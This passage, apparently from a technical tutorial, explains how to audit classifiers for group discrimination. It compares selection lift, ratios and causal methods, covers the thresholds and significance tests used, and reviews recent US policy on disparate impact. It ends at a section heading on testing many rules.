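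The measures agree on which group is worse off for any data, because this follows from algebra. The size of their disagreement about the worst rules comes almost entirely from one dataset, which has recorded credit outcomes instead of a classifier's predictions. The reversed foreign-worker code may also have increased the disagreement, because extended lift and the risk ratio treat a group with a 95% share very differently. With a correct list of protected groups, the rankings by these two measures might have shared more rules.

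### Choosing a difference or a ratio

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) compares the rate in a subgroup with the rate among everyone outside it. A difference of 0 and a ratio of 1 both mean that the two rates are equal, so the paper uses the same statistical test for both measures. The choice of measure affects how large a gap looks and where it ranks, but not whether there is a gap.

Differences and ratios diverge most when the bad outcome is rare. If a classifier marks 2% of one group's insurance claims as suspicious and 0.2% of everyone else's, the ratio is 10 and the difference is 1.8 percentage points. If another classifier refuses 90% of one group and 60% of the others, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is 30 percentage points. An auditor would investigate the insurance claims first if ranking by ratio, but the refusals first if ranking by difference.

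Ratios are also less stable when the comparison rate is low. If the 0.2% is one claim out of 500, a second suspicious claim in that group cuts the ratio from 10 to 5, while the difference falls only from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

Žliobaitė recommends against ratios, partly because of simulations with 10,000 artificial people. Each person gets a random score and a random group. The program then reassigns the groups of a chosen fraction of the people so that the protected people among them have the lowest scores. That fraction counts as the true amount of discrimination. The people with the highest scores get the good outcome. When the protected group was 90% of the population and only 10% of people got the good outcome, the ratios indicated strong discrimination in data that contained almost none.

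The plain difference can also be small even when the protected group is treated as badly as possible. If 90 of 100 people are in the protected group and ten people are refused, the refusal rates are only 11% and 0% even when all ten are protected. Žliobaitė's preferred measure, the normalised difference, divides the gap by the largest gap possible with the same group sizes and number of refusals. At the bank, where 105 people were refused, the gap would be largest if they were all 50 women and 55 of the others. It would then be 1.00 − 0.37 = 0.63. The actual gap of 0.50 is 79% of that, so the normalised difference is 0.79.

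The simulation was bound to favour the normalised difference. If the program makes a fifth of the decisions as unfavourable as possible to the protected group and leaves the rest to chance, the expected gap is a fifth of the largest possible gap, and the normalised difference measures exactly that fraction. Žliobaitė's other objection, which does not depend on the simulation, is that ratios are asymmetrical, since a disadvantage can take any value above 1 while an equally large advantage falls between 0 and 1. If the bank swapped its treatment of women and others, the ratio would change from 2.25 to 0.44, while the difference would change from 0.50 to −0.50. Taking the logarithm of the ratio, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* does, makes the two directions symmetrical (0.81 and −0.81).

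An auditor who reports a ratio must also state which outcome it counts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates classifiers in eight areas, reporting the difference in all of them and the ratio in some. Its bar exam classifier predicts who will pass, so a low ratio is bad for minority applicants, while its loan classifiers predict default, so a high ratio is bad for them.

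Lenders and colleagues chose the difference, but the ratio would probably put much the same rules at the top. They keep only rules with a confidence of at least 85%, so p1 is always between 0.85 and 1. If p1 were the same for every rule, both measures would depend only on p2 and would rank the rules identically. Because p1 varies a little, some close pairs can change places. A rule with rates of 85% and 40% ranks above one with rates of 100% and 50% by ratio (2.13 against 2.00) but below it by difference (45 points against 50). With either measure, their method would miss a disparity like the one in the insurance example, because a prediction that only 2% of a group receives cannot reach a confidence of 85%.

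## What negating the sensitive attribute shows

To get the comparison rate in selection lift, an auditor keeps a rule's context and negates its sensitive part. The rule about older saleswomen becomes:

not (sex = female) and (age = 60 to 69, occupation = sales), therefore low income

The program takes everyone who matches the context, leaves out those who match the sensitive itemset, and computes the share of the rest with the prediction "low income". Lenders and colleagues label this group "NOT Female, 60-69 years, working in Sales", and its rate is the 40% in the opening example. The classifier does not run again and no record changes, so anyone with a table of predictions can do the calculation.

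The 40% is the rate for a different group of people, not the rate the same women would have had as men. A gap between two groups equals the effect of sex only if the groups are alike in everything else that affects the prediction, and male and female salespeople in their sixties can differ in education, working hours and much else. The same condition applies to selection lift, which Lenders and colleagues introduce as a measure of "the impact of the sensitive features". When the sensitive part combines several attributes, it may not be obvious who belongs in the comparison group.

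### Negating a combination of attributes

"Not (female and Black)" is true of anyone who is male, or not Black, or both. Lenders and colleagues flag a rule about Black women in their thirties who work in management, and compare these women with people of the same age and occupation "but different demographics". Suppose the classifier predicts "low income" for 90% of the Black women in such a context, and the other people there are as follows (the numbers are made up).

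| Comparison group | People | Predicted "low income" | Rate | Gap to the Black women's 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 60 points |
| White women | 80 | 64 | 80% | 10 points |
| Black men | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 points |
| Complement group (all three) | 200 | 110 | 55% | 35 points |

Selection lift is 0.35, or 0.60 if the auditor compares Black women with white men only. The 55% rate is an average of one group that the classifier treats well and two that it treats almost as badly as Black women, and none of the three has a rate near 55%.

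The average also depends on how many people from each group are in the context. With 20 white women instead of 80, the rate in the complement group falls to 62 of 140, or 44%, and selection lift rises to 0.46, although the classifier treats every group as before. An auditor who ranks contexts by selection lift is therefore partly ranking them by the makeup of the complement group.

This can decide whether an audit finds the group. Lenders and colleagues keep a rule only if fewer than half of the complement group have the same prediction, so they would drop this one, where the share is 55%. If they compared Black women with white men, they would keep it. A method for finding disadvantaged combinations can thus miss one because other groups in the complement are also disadvantaged.

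The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the classifier ignores race and predicts "low income" for 80% of women and 30% of men. With the head counts in the table, it predicts "low income" for 100 of the 200 people in the complement group, so the rule about Black women has a selection lift of 0.30. The rule includes race even though race doesn't affect the predictions. An auditor can see this by comparing Black women with each of the other three groups separately. The gap is 50 points for white men and for Black men, and zero for white women.

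The pool becomes more mixed as the number of sensitive attributes grows. With two sexes and three categories of race, as in the income data, the complement of Black women contains five groups. If the auditor also treats age as sensitive and divides it into two bands, the complement of older Black women contains eleven groups.

Multiple and intersectional discrimination can be hard to tell apart in such data. In multiple discrimination, a person suffers separately as a woman and as a non-white person, while in intersectional discrimination she suffers as a non-white woman. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) states that non-discrimination law recognises only multiple discrimination. Legal scholars have feared that a test for multiple discrimination would miss intersectional cases, and Alvarez and Ruggieri found that it did. The classifier mentioned earlier, which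 gives the good outcome only to Black men and white women, is an extreme example of what such a test misses.

A report can easily mistake the complement group for the reference group. *A GUI for the Fair & Explainable Selective Classifier IFAC* (Lenders, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2025) describes an interface for reviewing flagged groups. One of these is white women with an associate degree (a two-year college degree) who work more than 50 hours a week. The classifier predicts a low income for all of them, and the selection lift is 0.68. By the paper's definition, subtracting 68% from 100% gives the rate of low-income predictions for everyone else with that degree and those hours, which in these data means white men, Black men and Black women. But the paper presents the resulting 32% as the rate for white men.

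The two readings may be close if most of the other people are white men. If white men made up 90% of that pool and the rest had a rate of 60%, the white men's own rate would be 29%. The readings could be far apart in a context with more Black workers. The code is public on GitHub, in calathea21's repository *IFAC* and in a second one, *IFAC_GUI*. Anyone who reuses it should check which group the program compares before reporting a gap "compared with white men".

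### When another attribute accounts for the gap

Even with a single attribute, where "not female" means men, the two groups may differ in something else that affects the classifier's predictions. Suppose it predicts "low income" for 90% of part-time salespeople and 30% of full-time ones, regardless of sex, and that 80% of the women but 20% of the men work part-time.

| | Women predicted "low income" | Men predicted "low income" |
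|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Full-time | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The rule "female and sales, therefore low income" has a selection lift of 0.36, although women and men who work equal hours have equal rates. Researchers who look for discrimination in data usually call this confounding, because the effect of working hours is mixed with the effect of sex.

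If the data include working hours, longer rules reveal the problem. The selection lift is zero for both "sales, part-time" and "sales, full-time". But a search treats the short rule and the longer ones as separate findings, so an auditor who doesn't look up the longer ones sees only the short rule's 0.36. The longer rules may also be missing because too few people match them or nobody recorded the hours.

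Confounding can also hide unequal treatment. In the next table, the classifier predicts "low income" 30 percentage points more often for women than for men with the same education. But most of the women have a degree and most of the men do not, so overall it predicts "low income" equally often for women and men.

| | Women predicted "low income" | Men predicted "low income" |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 40 of 80 (50%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
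| No degree | 20 of 20 (100%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Adding one relevant attribute to the context is sometimes not enough. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Analysis of Discrimination in Machine Learning*, give a made-up example of a college that admits 50% of male and 42% of female applicants. The rates are 33% and 27% among applicants with low test scores, and 75% and 65% among those with high scores, where the gap is larger than the overall one. The gap disappears only when the comparison also accounts for subject. Within each combination of score and subject, the college admits men and women at the same rate, but a larger share of the women apply for the subject that is harder to get into.

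### Whether working hours justify the gap or carry it

Suppose an auditor finds that the whole gap of 0.36 comes from working hours. Some would conclude that the classifier is fair to women in sales, while others would say that these women are disadvantaged through their working hours.

Lenders and colleagues lean towards the first view in one example, where the program has flagged a prediction that a manager has a low income. Many of the white men in the comparison work longer hours and have more education than she does. Part-time workers earn less than full-time ones, so a human reviewer could reasonably let the prediction stand. For the bank in the opening example, annual income affects how large a loan someone can repay, whatever the reason for that income. According to *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), American law does not necessarily forbid using an attribute that is relevant to the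 business, even if it correlates with a protected attribute and can act as a proxy for it.

On the other view, the auditor has to ask why women work fewer hours. They may be caring for relatives, or employers may have offered them only part-time posts. A bank that refuses them then adds to that disadvantage. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* discusses a similar dispute over pay. A study finds that women in a company earn less per hour than men in equivalent positions, and a rebuttal shows that the gap disappears once the analysis adjusts for college grades and performance reviews. But the reviews may themselves be unfair to women, in which case adjusting for them hides part of the discrimination.

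The data alone are not enough to choose between the two views. If "part-time" and "full-time" in the table of working hours were two districts of a city, and the women and men were Black and white applicants, the gap would still be 0.36 overall and zero within each district. Yet few people would accept that the district justifies the refusals, since this is the pattern of redlining. Choosing between the views requires judging whether the attribute is relevant to the decision, and whether the decision-maker should answer for inequalities that arose elsewhere.

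In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for graduate study. Within departments, the gap mostly vanished or reversed. One large department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male ones, but only 108 women applied there, compared with 825 men. Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning*, conclude that the choice of department explains the gap and that no gender discrimination occurred. That conclusion holds only if discrimination did not influence which departments women chose. If women avoided some departments because of a reputation for treating women badly, their choices would reflect discrimination, and the admission figures would be the same.

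In Students for Fair Admissions' lawsuit against Harvard, the experts disagreed about which attributes to hold equal. The plaintiff's expert estimated that an Asian-American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he were white and had the same other characteristics. Harvard's expert added more attributes to the model, including interview performance, and argued that the disparity then disappeared.

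If a person's sex influences their working hours, then hours are a mediator, meaning a step on the path from sex to the prediction. They are not a confounder in the strict sense, because a confounder influences both sex and the prediction, and working hours don't influence anyone's sex. Holding a mediator equal removes part of the effect of sex on the prediction, whereas holding a confounder equal removes a distortion. Whether an auditor should hold hours equal depends on whether that part of the effect counts as discrimination.

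Rule mining does not make this distinction. Any non-sensitive attribute can enter a context, and the comparison holds everything in the context equal, so a context can hold too much equal as well as too little. A rule about Black applicants in one district compares them with other applicants there, so it cannot show a disadvantage that comes from the district. Likewise, a comparison among salespeople leaves out any disadvantage women suffer because employers steer them into sales and men into management.

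### Making the analyst name the justifying attributes

DiscriLens, the interactive program that Wang and colleagues built, makes the analyst settle these questions before it lists any groups. It divides the non-sensitive attributes into three kinds:

- Resolving attributes can justify a difference in outcomes, as the choice of subject does in the admissions example.
- Proxy attributes stand in for the sensitive one and cannot justify anything, as with a postcode that reveals race.
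- Context attributes are all the others.

The program first proposes resolving attributes by searching the data for attributes, other than the sensitive one, that appear to influence the outcome directly. The analyst can change this list. The program then mines rules much as described earlier, but with the FP-Growth algorithm. Finally, it compares the two groups within each context. A gap above the chosen threshold counts as potential discrimination only if the context fixes every resolving attribute and contains no proxy. In one example from the Adult data, the context is federal employees with little education who work more than 65 hours a week. The classifier predicts a low income for all of the women and 80% of the men.

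If working hours were a resolving attribute, DiscriLens would not report the rule about women in sales, because the rule's context does not specify hours. If the analyst drags hours out of the list of resolving attributes, the rule can reappear. The program updates its findings after each change, so the analyst can see how much a finding depends on that choice.

The proposed list needs scrutiny, especially when the outcome is a classifier's prediction. The attributes that directly influence a prediction are the classifier's inputs, which can include a postcode. That direct influence does not justify using the postcode, and only the analyst can remove it from the list. Wang and colleagues say there is generally no ground truth about which attributes are resolving and which are proxies.

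Requiring all the resolving attributes in every context also makes the groups small. Four such attributes with five values each give 625 combinations, so 3,600 records would average fewer than six people per combination, women and men together. The program handles only one sensitive attribute at a time. This avoids comparing Black women with a mixed group of everyone else, but it also prevents the program from examining combinations such as race and sex. The program does not account for unrecorded attributes.

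Wang and colleagues tested DiscriLens on 16 engineering postgraduates, who answered questions about discriminatory groups using it and a simpler display. They were faster with DiscriLens, and significantly more accurate in all but one comparison. The study shows that people can read the DiscriLens display, but it did not test whether analysts choose the right resolving attributes or whether the groups they find really suffer discrimination.

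### Reweighting people before comparing them

Splitting people by every relevant attribute soon leaves too few in each group. Propensity-score methods avoid this by reducing all those attributes to one number. A person's propensity score is the probability that someone with his or her other characteristics belongs to the protected group. If x stands for those characteristics, then

e(x) = Pr(protected | x)

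Some methods match each woman with men who have similar scores. Qureshi and colleagues keep everyone in the comparison and give each man a weight of e(x) / (1 − e(x)), so men whose characteristics are typical of women count more.

In the example of working hours, 80 of the 100 part-timers are women, so a part-timer has a propensity score of 0.8 and a part-time man gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. A full-time man gets 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The 20 part-time men now count as 80 people and the 80 full-time men as 20, which matches the women's working hours. The men's weighted rate is

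(18 × 4 + 24 × 0.25) / (20 × 4 + 80 × 0.25) = 78/100 = 78%

This equals the women's rate, so the weighted gap is zero. Qureshi and colleagues call this gap the causal risk difference.

They compute the gap separately for each person, among the 15 people most like her. In their example, these are seven women, four of whom had a bad outcome, and eight men, three of whom did. The unweighted gap in bad outcomes is 4/7 − 3/8 = 0.20. If the five men with good outcomes have a propensity score of 0.8 and the other three a score of 0.5, each of the five gets a weight of 4 and each of the three a weight of 1. The gap rises to 4/7 − 3/23 = 0.44, because the men who most resemble women had good outcomes. If the five instead have a propensity score of 0, they get no weight, and the gap becomes 4/7 − 3/3 = −0.43, which looks like favouritism towards women. But this compares seven women with only three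 men, all of whom had bad outcomes, and weighting can't make up for a shortage of comparable men.

Qureshi and colleagues tried the method on two sets of census records, Adult and Census Income, counting an income of $50,000 or less as the bad outcome. The plain gap overstated discrimination in nearly every band of propensity scores, and by more in the Census Income data. To describe who was affected, they fitted a regression tree, which splits people into groups step by step using their attributes, much as a rule's context does. Among women with low incomes in the Census Income data, the average causal risk difference was 0.18, and it was 0.36 in the worst-affected group that the tree identified. The outcomes here are recorded incomes, but the same calculation works for a classifier's predictions.

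Calling the result causal requires strong assumptions. Weighting can balance an unrecorded attribute only if it correlates with a recorded one. The choice of attributes also matters. Qureshi and colleagues pick those that correlate with both sex and income and remove those that nearly duplicate sex. Working hours could meet both criteria, and so could a job title that women have trouble getting. The method then treats differences in hours and titles as explained, which assumes the first of the two views above without an argument for it. This fits the researchers' aim of measuring only direct discrimination.

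### Changing the attribute in the classifier's input

An auditor who can run the classifier may use a different test. The auditor changes only "female" to "male" in each woman's record, runs the classifier again and counts the predictions that change. A newcomer might think "negating" refers to this test.

The results can differ from selection lift in both directions. In the working-hours example, the classifier does not use sex, so no prediction changes, although selection lift is 0.36. In the degree example, selection lift is zero, but if the 30-point difference comes from the classifier's use of sex, changing that input would change the predictions for about 30 of the 100 women.

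A classifier that never receives sex as an input always passes this test, even if it has learned to use postcodes or job titles in its place. Changing one value can also produce unrealistic records. The Adult data have a column with values such as "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex of a married woman produces a record with the values "male" and "wife", and the classifier may have learned nothing useful about such records.

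Researchers have run similar tests on human decision-makers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers made-up CVs that were identical except for the name. CVs with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, an advantage equal to eight extra years of experience. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, such studies mainly test blindness, meaning whether the decision-maker uses the sensitive attribute directly. The paired CVs shared details such as the applicant's neighbourhood, so the study probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics matter in real applications.

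*Causal Fairness Analysis* matches the comparison with all else equal to the American legal doctrine of disparate treatment. Under that doctrine, a claimant can argue that a similarly situated person outside the protected group would have fared better.

The philosopher Lily Hu objects to the idea of changing race and nothing else. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) summarises her argument that race shapes people's other characteristics, so it makes no sense to imagine switching it while their qualifications and everything else stay fixed. Researchers face a practical version of this problem when they design experiments. In a study of car dealers, Ayres and Siegelman trained Black and white testers to dress alike, follow the same script and arrive in similar rented cars, but did not try to remove differences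 in accent. One could defend that choice by saying that accent is part of what race means to a dealer, but one could say the same of clothes, which the study did standardise.

### Asking a causal model

In a causal model, changing the sensitive attribute also changes whatever depends on it. Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a bank whose classifier uses only salary and account balance. It rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. Changing only her recorded sex would not change the decision, since the classifier does not use it. Their causal model assumes that sex affects both salary and balance, so it gives her a male counterpart with a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852.

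Suppose a much simpler model gives every man a salary of 42,000 and every woman 30,000, plus or minus a personal amount unrelated to sex.

1. **Abduction.** Work out the personal amount from what is known about the woman. She earns 35,000, so hers is 5,000.
2. **Action.** Set sex to male.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything that depends on sex, keeping the personal amount. Her counterpart earns 42,000 + 5,000 = 47,000, and his account balance follows from the model's next equation.

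One could now run the classifier on the counterpart and see whether the decision changes. A classifier that always gives a person and the counterpart the same decision is called counterfactually fair. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead compare groups of real people, because a single pair may be a fluke. They take the k women most similar to the applicant and the k men most similar to her male counterpart, and subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. (Ordinary situation testing looks for men similar to the woman herself.) If the two rates are p_c and p_t, the lower limit for the true gap at 95% confidence is

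p_c − p_t − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

If 12 of 15 women and 6 of 15 men are rejected, the gap is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and its lower limit is 0.13. The gap counts as statistically significant because the lower limit is above zero.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, this method found more cases of possible discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It found some even when the classifier was counterfactually fair, which can happen when an applicant is close to the borderline and people like her fall on both sides of it. But the higher count largely follows from the assumptions in the causal model, so the extra cases are only as credible as those assumptions. For example, if the woman would have earned more as a man under the model, the method compares her with better-paid men, whom a bank rejects less often.

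For the women in sales, the answer depends on how the causal model treats working hours. If sex influences hours and nothing else distorts the comparison, the women's male counterparts would work the men's hours on average. Their rate would be 42%, and the whole gap of 0.36 would count as an effect of sex. But the difference in hours may exist only among this bank's applicants, for example because the bank advertised to part-time staff in shops that employ mostly women. A model that reflects this keeps the women's hours the same when their sex is changed, and the gap is zero. Both models are compatible with the same 200 predictions.

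Alvarez and Ruggieri also assume that no hidden factor influences two of the attributes at once, that influences never run in a circle, and that each person's individual part is added on. They consider the first assumption especially risky because it is hard to test. They argue that critics such as Hu overlook that a well-specified causal model can let other characteristics change along with race or sex. This answers the complaint about holding everything else fixed, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the model is well specified. Even two models that predict the same results for every possible experiment can disagree about what would have happened to a particular person. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that the model can't be checked against a ground truth. They want domain experts and other stakeholders to help draw it up as an agreed view of the problem, which may still be wrong.

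## Choosing the thresholds that decide which rules count

Whichever comparison group an auditor uses, most rules show some gap, and the auditor has to decide which gaps are large enough and certain enough to act on. Lenders and colleagues keep a rule about a disadvantaged group only if it meets four conditions:

- The rule's support is at least 1% of the records being mined.
- Its confidence is at least 85%.
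- Its confidence minus its selection lift is below 0.5.
- A test of statistical significance gives a p-value below 0.01.

In their interface, Lenders and colleagues require a selection lift above 0.4 and the same p-value. The researchers chose these numbers themselves, and changing them changes which groups an audit finds.

### Minimum support and minimum confidence

A minimum support restricts the search to contexts where at least a set number of people in the protected group got the bad outcome. Pedreschi and colleagues call this a natural requirement in discrimination analysis. It also removes many rules that have high confidence only by chance. If 30% of bank customers have bad credit, 9% of random two-person groups will have a confidence of 100%, compared with only 0.2% of five-person groups.

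In the German credit data, Ruggieri and colleagues found higher lifts as they lowered the minimum support. Three of their rules, all about people who had been in their jobs for one to four years, show this pattern.

| Group | People with bad credit | Confidence | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as non-single women, skilled job, own real estate | 11 | 48% | 2.39 |
| Over 52.6, two existing credits | 5 | 100% | 3.60 |
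| Over 52.6, large savings | 2 | 100% | 9 |

Lift is highest for rules based on the fewest records, so an auditor who ranks rules by lift without setting a minimum support will see mostly tiny groups at the top of the list.

A minimum confidence of 85% is stricter when the prediction is less common. The random forest that Lenders and colleagues trained on the income data predicts "low income" for 91% of all Black women, so a rule about Black women passes even if its confidence is only average for that group. They also tested their method on Wisconsin court records, where the classifier predicts that 41% of Black defendants will reoffend, so a rule about them needs a confidence more than twice the group's average to pass.

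With a fixed minimum, a single prediction can also decide whether a rule passes. In a group of 20, a rule passes if 17 people receive the prediction and fails if 16 do. If the classifier's long-run rate for such a group is 85%, about 35% of random samples of 20 will fall below the minimum. A group with a rate of 80% usually fails, even if the rate in the complement group is only 5%.

### The 0.5 condition looks only at the comparison group

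Selection lift is p1 − p2, where p1 is the rule's confidence and p2 is the rate in the complement group. Therefore

confidence − selection lift = p1 − (p1 − p2) = p2

The group's own rate cancels out, so the condition is just that p2 is below 0.5. With only two possible predictions, this means that most of the complement group get the opposite prediction.

Lenders and colleagues reverse this in their text, writing that they select groups for which negating the sensitive part gives a higher confidence for the same prediction than for the opposite one. By that description, they would keep the rule about older saleswomen only if the classifier also predicted "low income" for most of the other older salespeople. Their formula and proof require the opposite, as does their example, in which the classifier predicts "low income" for 40% of the other salespeople. The formula is therefore the correct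 version to reuse.

The condition picks out contexts where the usual prediction differs for people outside the group, but it can keep a smaller disparity and drop a larger one, as these made-up rates show.

| "Low income" in the group | "Low income" in the complement | Gap | "High income" in each | 0.5 condition | Interface's 0.4 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 49% | 36 points | 15% and 51% | keeps | drops |
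| 99% | 51% | 48 points | 1% and 49% | drops | keeps |

Suppose a classifier gives the unfavourable prediction to 99% of a subgroup and 51% of the complement group. People in the complement group are then 49 times as likely to get the favourable prediction. If the rates are 85% and 49%, they are 3.4 times as likely. Requiring the complement group's rate to be below 0.5 flags only the second case, where the disparity is smaller.

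Together with the minimum confidence, the condition guarantees a gap of more than 35 points. However, it excludes every context in which most people outside the group also get the bad prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts "low income" for all of the women in a poorly paid occupation and 55% of the men. The condition drops the rule about the women, even though the gap is 45 points. An auditor who cares about low-paid workers would do better with a cut-off on the gap itself.

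### The cut-off α and the numbers used in law

In 2008, the Pisa group defined discriminatory rules by a threshold on extended lift, called α (alpha). A rule is α-discriminatory if its extended lift is at least α, and α-protective if it is lower. In an example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 25% of people in New York City and 75% of Black people there have bad credit. The rule that predicts bad credit for Black people in the city therefore has an extended lift of 3, and it counts as discriminatory if the analyst sets α at 3. For outcomes with two values, Ruggieri and colleagues also define a strong version that applies α to glift.

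Ruggieri and colleagues describe α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, but they let the analyst choose its value. With α = 3 in the German data, a rule about people recorded as non-single women whose savings were unknown is acceptable because its extended lift is 1.52. A rule about older people recorded as non-single women who wanted a used car is discriminatory, with a lift of 6.06. α does not account for the number of people behind each rule, which is 13 people with bad credit for the acceptable rule and three for the discriminatory one.

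No legal system uses extended lift as such. Pedreschi and colleagues reported in 2012 that European and American courts favour the two ratios discussed earlier, while British law mentions the difference between two rates. The best-known threshold is the American **four-fifths rule**, a limit on the granting ratio. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A ratio below 80% may not count if it is based on small numbers, and a ratio above 80% may count if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

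Four-fifths of a selection rate can correspond to very different gaps in denial rates.

| Denial rate in the most successful group | Denial rate above which the rule applies | Gap | Ratio of denial rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 23.2% | 19.2 points | 5.8 |
| 40% | 52% | 12 points | 1.3 |
| 90% | 92% | 2 points | 1.02 |

An auditor cannot turn the four-fifths rule into a single value of α or a single cut-off on selection lift, because the gap in refusal rates that the rule allows depends on how many people are hired. An employer that rarely refuses anyone could refuse one group more than five times as often as another and still satisfy the rule, but if hardly anyone is hired, a gap of just over two percentage points violates it. The rule also differs from selection lift in that it compares each group with the most successful one, as contrasted lift does.

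### American federal policy since 2025

The four-fifths rule has lost much of its official backing. It belongs to disparate impact doctrine, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, which does not require proof of intent. President Trump signed an executive order against this kind of liability in April 2025. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional because they encourage race-conscious decisions. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the Guidelines from its federal hiring rules.

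The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on employment discrimination, plans to rescind the Guidelines too. The National Law Review reported that an official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and that the EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was at the White House for review in October.

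Other agencies have stopped enforcing the disparate impact doctrine. The Education Department rescinded its rule in July 2026 and now treats a harmful school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports.

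The agencies cannot repeal a statute, and the Civil Rights Act still contains disparate-impact provisions for employment. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that these provisions cover hiring with AI. Burrows is a former EEOC chair and writes as a critic of the administration's policy.

The Supreme Court may soon change how courts use such figures. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) describes a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, who say that a race-neutral admissions policy is meant to disadvantage Asian American children. A court dismissed the suit because these children's share of those admitted was not below their share of applicants. Dividing one share by the other gives the extended granting ratio. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate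 harm to prove intentional discrimination. The ruling could also affect employment cases, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

An auditor can still report whether a ratio is below 0.8, since many readers know the benchmark. But 0.8 is only a rule of thumb for enforcement, and a ratio above or below it does not determine whether a classifier is lawful.

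### Testing whether chance could explain a gap

If a classifier predicts "low income" for 9 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men in a context, the gap among those 20 people is exactly 50 percentage points. A significance test matters when the auditor wants to generalize to future applicants, because another 20 people might give a different gap.

Lenders and colleagues use the two-proportion z-test. It divides the gap by the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

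z = (p1 − p2) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2)]

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people in the two groups, and p is the rate in both groups together. For the 20 people, p is 13/20 = 0.65, so

z = 0.50 / √[0.65 × 0.35 × (1/10 + 1/10)] = 0.50 / 0.213 = 2.34

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the underlying rates were equal. For z = 2.34 it is 0.019, so the rule fails the 0.01 threshold, which requires z above 2.58. With twice as many people and the same rates, the rule would pass.

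| People in each group | Predicted "low income" | z | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 4 | 2.34 | 0.019 | 14 to 86 points |
| 20 | 18 and 8 | 3.31 | 0.0009 | 25 to 75 points |
| 100 | 90 and 40 | 7.41 | below 0.000001 | 39 to 61 points |

The other filters that Lenders and colleagues use leave few rules for the significance test to remove. The smallest gap that passes those filters is just over 35 percentage points. If the complement group is at least as large as the protected group, a gap that large is always significant once the protected group has about two dozen members, so the test can remove only rules about smaller groups.

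The confidence intervals in the table show the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well, but they use a simple approximation that is unreliable for groups as small as ten. Cozzi, Perotti and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold, because it ignores sampling error and treats small groups like large ones. As Genga, Allodi and Zannone (2019) explain in *Unveiling Systematic Biases in Decisional Processes*, Pedreschi and colleagues (2009) used the lower end of the confidence interval to judge the level of discrimination.

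Requiring the lower end of a gap's interval to reach the cut-off is a much stricter standard for small groups. With 100 people in each group, the gap of 50 points exceeds the interface's cut-off of 40, but the lower end of its interval is only 39. At these rates, the lower end would reach 40 with about 127 people in each group.

A rule about a small subgroup can have a confidence of 100% even if the classifier's long-run rate for that subgroup is much lower. The interface's example is white women with an associate degree who work more than 50 hours a week. The test set of 1,200 people contains four such women, so the set of 3,600 used for mining probably contained about a dozen. If the classifier predicted "low income" for 78% of such women in the long run, it would still predict it for all 12 in about one sample in twenty.

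### A significant rule about two people

The z-test is an approximation that fails when the counts are very small. **Fisher's exact test** avoids the approximation by counting the possible arrangements. In the German credit rule with an extended lift of 9, the context contains 18 people, and the only two with bad credit are also the only two older than 52.6. There are 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 ways to choose two people out of 18. If age and credit were unrelated, each pair would be equally likely to be the two with bad credit, and only one pair is the two older people. The p-value is therefore 1/153, or about 0.0065.

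The rule passes the 0.01 significance threshold, although it describes only two people. The z-test gives z = 4.24 and a p-value of about 0.00002, which is roughly 300 times too small. The rule would also pass Lenders and colleagues' other filters, because its confidence is 100%, nobody in the complement group had bad credit, and two people are at least 1% of any group of up to 200. Requiring at least three people would exclude it.

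The exact test is correct if the auditor chose this group before seeing the data, but Ruggieri and colleagues found the group by searching millions of combinations. If an auditor looks at 1,000 unrelated contexts of 18 people, each with two older people and two people with bad credit, the two older people will be the two with bad credit in about six or seven contexts by chance.

### Testing more than a million rules

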